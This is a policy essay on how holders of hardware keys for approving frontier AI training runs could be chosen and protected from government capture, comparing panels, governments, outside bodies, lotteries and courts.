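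A better rule would set different requirements for replacing a keyholder and for changing the panel. Changing the panel or the number of signatures required would still take seven holders, but five holders and five panel members could together appoint a successor. Outgoing holders would keep their keys until their successors' keys worked, and the panel would approve a few reserves in advance in case a holder died.

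This version is less likely to get stuck, but it would take five holders, instead of three, to refuse a captured panel's candidate. It also lets five captured holders refuse an honest panel's candidates. Seating candidates automatically after a deadline, as Sri Lanka did in 2015, would stop captured holders from blocking them but leave no protection against a captured panel. The designers would have to decide whether they trusted the panel or the holders more. Nobody has tested any of these rules on AI keyholders, so these conclusions are inferences from the example and from other institutions.

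### Four ways to choose

A different selector could also replace the panel. The ratings below are inferences too, and they assume that no single parliament can change the valid-key list.

| Who chooses | A parliament rewrites its law | Somebody coerces the holders | Deadlock | The group is already captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each participating government | Affects only that country's seats | Weak, because each government can instruct its own holder | Low, unless a government leaves its seat empty | An election may replace one country's holder |
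| The current holders | Strong, because parliaments have no part in the choice | Weak, because coerced holders can choose more people like themselves | Low, except when votes are tied | No recovery from inside |
| Several outside bodies | Strong if the bodies are in different countries | Moderate if the holders also live in different countries | Usually limited to one body's seats | Slow recovery as terms end, if the captured holders cannot refuse successors |
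| Lot | Strong if no parliament controls the pool | Hard to prepare in advance, easier after the draw | Very low | Slow recovery, on the same condition |

States would probably find it easiest to accept a system in which governments choose the keyholders. Ansari notes that the power to disable chips remotely would give whoever held it leverage over other countries, which many states would find unacceptable. If each government chose its own keyholder, no state would have to trust a foreign panel. But the keyholders would be poor protection against their own governments.

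Letting the current holders choose replacements works for the League of Entropy, whose members have little to gain from controlling a source of random numbers. AI keys would be far more valuable, so a majority of the holders would have more reason to squeeze out the rest through their choice of replacements.

How well the holders could resist coercion depends less on who chose them than on where they live. Renewing the shares of a single key helps against somebody who extracts them one at a time, because he must get enough of them between one renewal and the next. It does not help if the police can make five people sign on the same day. Desmedt and Jajodia describe how holders who see an attack coming can give the endangered members no new shares and raise the number of shares needed to use the key.

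A lottery needs a number that nobody could have chosen or predicted. The organisers could publish a numbered list of eligible people, announce which of the League of Entropy's future random numbers they would use, and let anyone check the result. But the lottery would then depend on another group of keyholders, because the League creates each number from the partial signatures of more than half its members, and a majority that colluded could learn the number early.

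How well a lottery works also depends on who is in the pool. If 20 percent of the people in a large pool would obey a certain government, the chance that such people hold at least five of the nine keys at any one time is about 2 percent. If 40 percent would obey, the chance is about 27 percent. The chance that this happens at some point over many years of replacements is higher.

None of the four methods can quickly rescue a group that is already captured. If attackers have stolen enough top-level keys to sign a new list, The Update Framework advises replacing the keys through a separate channel, but it calls safe recovery "nearly impossible". For AI chips, that channel might be an emergency key in the manufacturer's safe. The manufacturer would then choose the keyholders as a last resort, and a government could pressure it. The choice of the first nine holders may therefore matter more than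 any later choice.

Several outside bodies seem best placed to choose replacement keyholders, with a lottery as the fallback. At least five bodies would fill the nine seats, and the bodies in any one country would fill no more than two. A government that captured every selecting body in its own country would control at most two keys, too few to approve a training run, stop one or block a change to the rules. If a body missed its deadline, a lottery among qualified people named by the other bodies would fill the seat. Seven keyholders would have to sign any change to the list of bodies.

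The holders would also need rules about conflicts of interest. ICANN bars its own employees and people directly affiliated with the company VeriSign from serving as root-key volunteers, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. A similar rule for AI keys would exclude anyone who works for a developer, a chip manufacturer or a data centre operator. The bodies themselves should have leaders whom no government appoints. All of these recommendations are inferences from courts, regulators and the arithmetic, because no AI keyholders exist yet to study.

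### Could physical control defeat the keys?

A government that controls a data centre may be able to break into the chips instead of obtaining signatures. Ansari finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between the security of existing chips and the security needed to resist a state with physical access. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in SGX, an Intel system meant to protect programs even from a computer's owner. Ansari therefore does not expect any hardware to be completely tamper-proof, and recommends hardware that reveals tampering, much as international nuclear inspections do.

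If the hardware only reveals tampering, the keys will not stop a determined state. They would still prevent it from running a prohibited job with five lawful-looking signatures, and breaking in would give other countries a reason to respond. This assumes that inspectors can reach the chips and that other countries would respond in time. Protecting the choice of keyholders is worthwhile only if breaking the hardware is harder or more conspicuous than capturing the selectors.

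The keys also have no effect on chips that lack the checks. According to Ansari, start-ups have already begun training models with up to 10 billion parameters across computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. If developers could train frontier models the same way on older chips, the keyholders would have less control over frontier AI development.

### Are courts a good comparison?

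Most of the evidence about captured selectors comes from courts, and keyholders differ from judges in two important ways. Courts need other people to obey their rulings, so Poland's coalition could disregard a Constitutional Tribunal it considered unlawful. Nobody can disregard a keyholder's refusal in this way if the chips won't run without the keyholder's approval. A keyholder's mistake may also be permanent, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights have spread, while a later court can overrule a bad judgment.

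Capture might also be harder to notice among keyholders. Judges usually publish reasons and decide many cases, which allowed Szente to compare how Hungary's constitutional judges voted. Keyholders might make only a few major decisions a year, so a group loyal to the government could behave well until the government wanted a particular signature. Three years is a short time to take over a court, but AI could change so much in that time that the keys no longer matter, or matter far more.

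In other ways, keyholders are easier to protect than judges. They can live in different countries, and their hardware can enforce a voting rule that no single parliament can amend.

A blocking minority is the same size on a court's selecting body and on a keyholders' panel, so the arithmetic applies equally to both. Governments have similar reasons to want control of either. The studies of how new judges ruled are a weaker guide to keyholders' decisions, because they mostly covered disputes over laws, rights and property. A keyholder deciding whether a training run was safe would depend much more on technical advice, and the advisers might have more influence than whoever chose the keyholder.

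### Who elected the keyholders?

If nine unelected people could stop a project that an elected government wanted, voters might reasonably ask who gave those nine that power. Letting governments choose the keyholders is a fair answer within one democracy, but AI affects people in every country. Forethought concedes that its group of nine founding states is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

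Giving the keyholders a narrower job would help. Elected governments could write the rules for training runs, and the keyholders would decide only whether a particular run complied and publish their reasons whenever they refused one. Judges get much of their legitimacy from applying laws that other people made. The keyholders would still have some discretion where the rules were vague, and vague rules are likely for a technology that changes quickly.

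Elected governments would also need a way to replace holders who abused their veto. If one parliament could do this alone, it would be the easiest way to capture the keys. A safer override might require agreement from parliaments in two thirds of the participating countries, followed by a delay of several months. This would be slow in an emergency, and some of those countries might have captured governments themselves. But a government that wanted to take over the keys would have to win votes in many countries where it cannot change who does the choosing.
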